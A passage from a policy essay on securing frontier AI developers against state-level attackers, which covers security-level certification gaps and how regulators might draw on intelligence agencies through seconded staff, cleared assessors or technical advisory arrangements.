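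This fits reasonably well with the more pessimistic views. The IFP essay said that no existing facility could make full use of frontier AI systems while defending them against the most capable states. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* reports that some experts think today's commercial products cannot protect internet-connected systems from states at all. It may soon be possible to secure a sealed building with a narrow purpose, but a company that trains new models every few months and serves millions of customers is much harder to protect.

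Nobody can now give a commercial frontier developer an SL5 certificate that other experts would have to accept. An SL4 certificate would be more plausible, but it would still be one team's opinion. RAND has turned SL3 into a detailed list of controls, and there is a draft standard for SL5, but no comparable standard for SL4 appears to be public.

### Ways to join authority and knowledge

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, compares seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It describes how Congress could create an AI Safety and Security Institute in the Commerce Department with the power to inspect developers, use government teams to attack their systems, and punish violations. The study rates this the best of its four options for stopping state attackers, but also the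 heaviest burden on industry.

Congress hasn't passed such a law, but existing authorities could borrow some of the missing knowledge.

**Seconded staff.** An intelligence or cybersecurity agency could lend a regulator a few specialists for a year or two. This would be quick and fairly cheap, and New York could probably pay its share from developers' fees. Even two or three specialists could greatly improve the regulator's questions. But they couldn't share classified details with colleagues who lacked clearance, and a developer might reasonably ask whether they were still working for their old agency. The AI Office could borrow specialists from EU countries' agencies, though American developers would probably object to some of them.

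**Cleared assessors.** A government could give private assessors security clearances and brief them on current threats. The assessors would then test developers' security and report to the regulator. The IFP essay recommends faster clearances for important people in the industry so that agencies can share intelligence with them. Companies might prefer cleared assessors to having intelligence officers in their offices. But the assessors would still lack a state's tools, and few people know both AI infrastructure and intelligence work. The government could also end an assessor's career by withdrawing a clearance, so the assessor would depend on the government as well as on the client.

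**A technical agency could advise the regulator.** The agency would run the test or study the evidence, and the regulator would keep the power to act. Britain already does something similar for essential services such as energy and water, where the NCSC gives technical advice and other bodies enforce the rules. The IFP essay proposes that the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every three months, using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and deception. This would be the most realistic test available, but it would also give intelligence agencies detailed knowledge of each company's weaknesses.

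Voluntary threat detection would be easier to start. IAPS's *After Mythos* recommends that the NSA offer it to developers and data centres, as the agency already does for other companies. This could catch real intruders, but a regulator would see the results only if the developer agreed to share them.

Secret evidence is a problem for all three arrangements. If a regulator fined a developer because an intelligence agency considered the developer's defences weak, the developer would ask to see the evidence. A court might reject a penalty that the regulator could not explain, and the agency might prefer to drop the case than reveal its methods.

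The best solution is probably to use secret knowledge to decide where to look and ordinary evidence to prove what is wrong. A seconded specialist who knows that a foreign service tampers with a certain kind of network card couldn't tell the regulator how it does so, but could suggest asking how the developer inspects its network cards before installing them. If the developer had claimed to check all its hardware but couldn't produce any inspection records, the regulator would have a case it could take to court without mentioning the foreign service.
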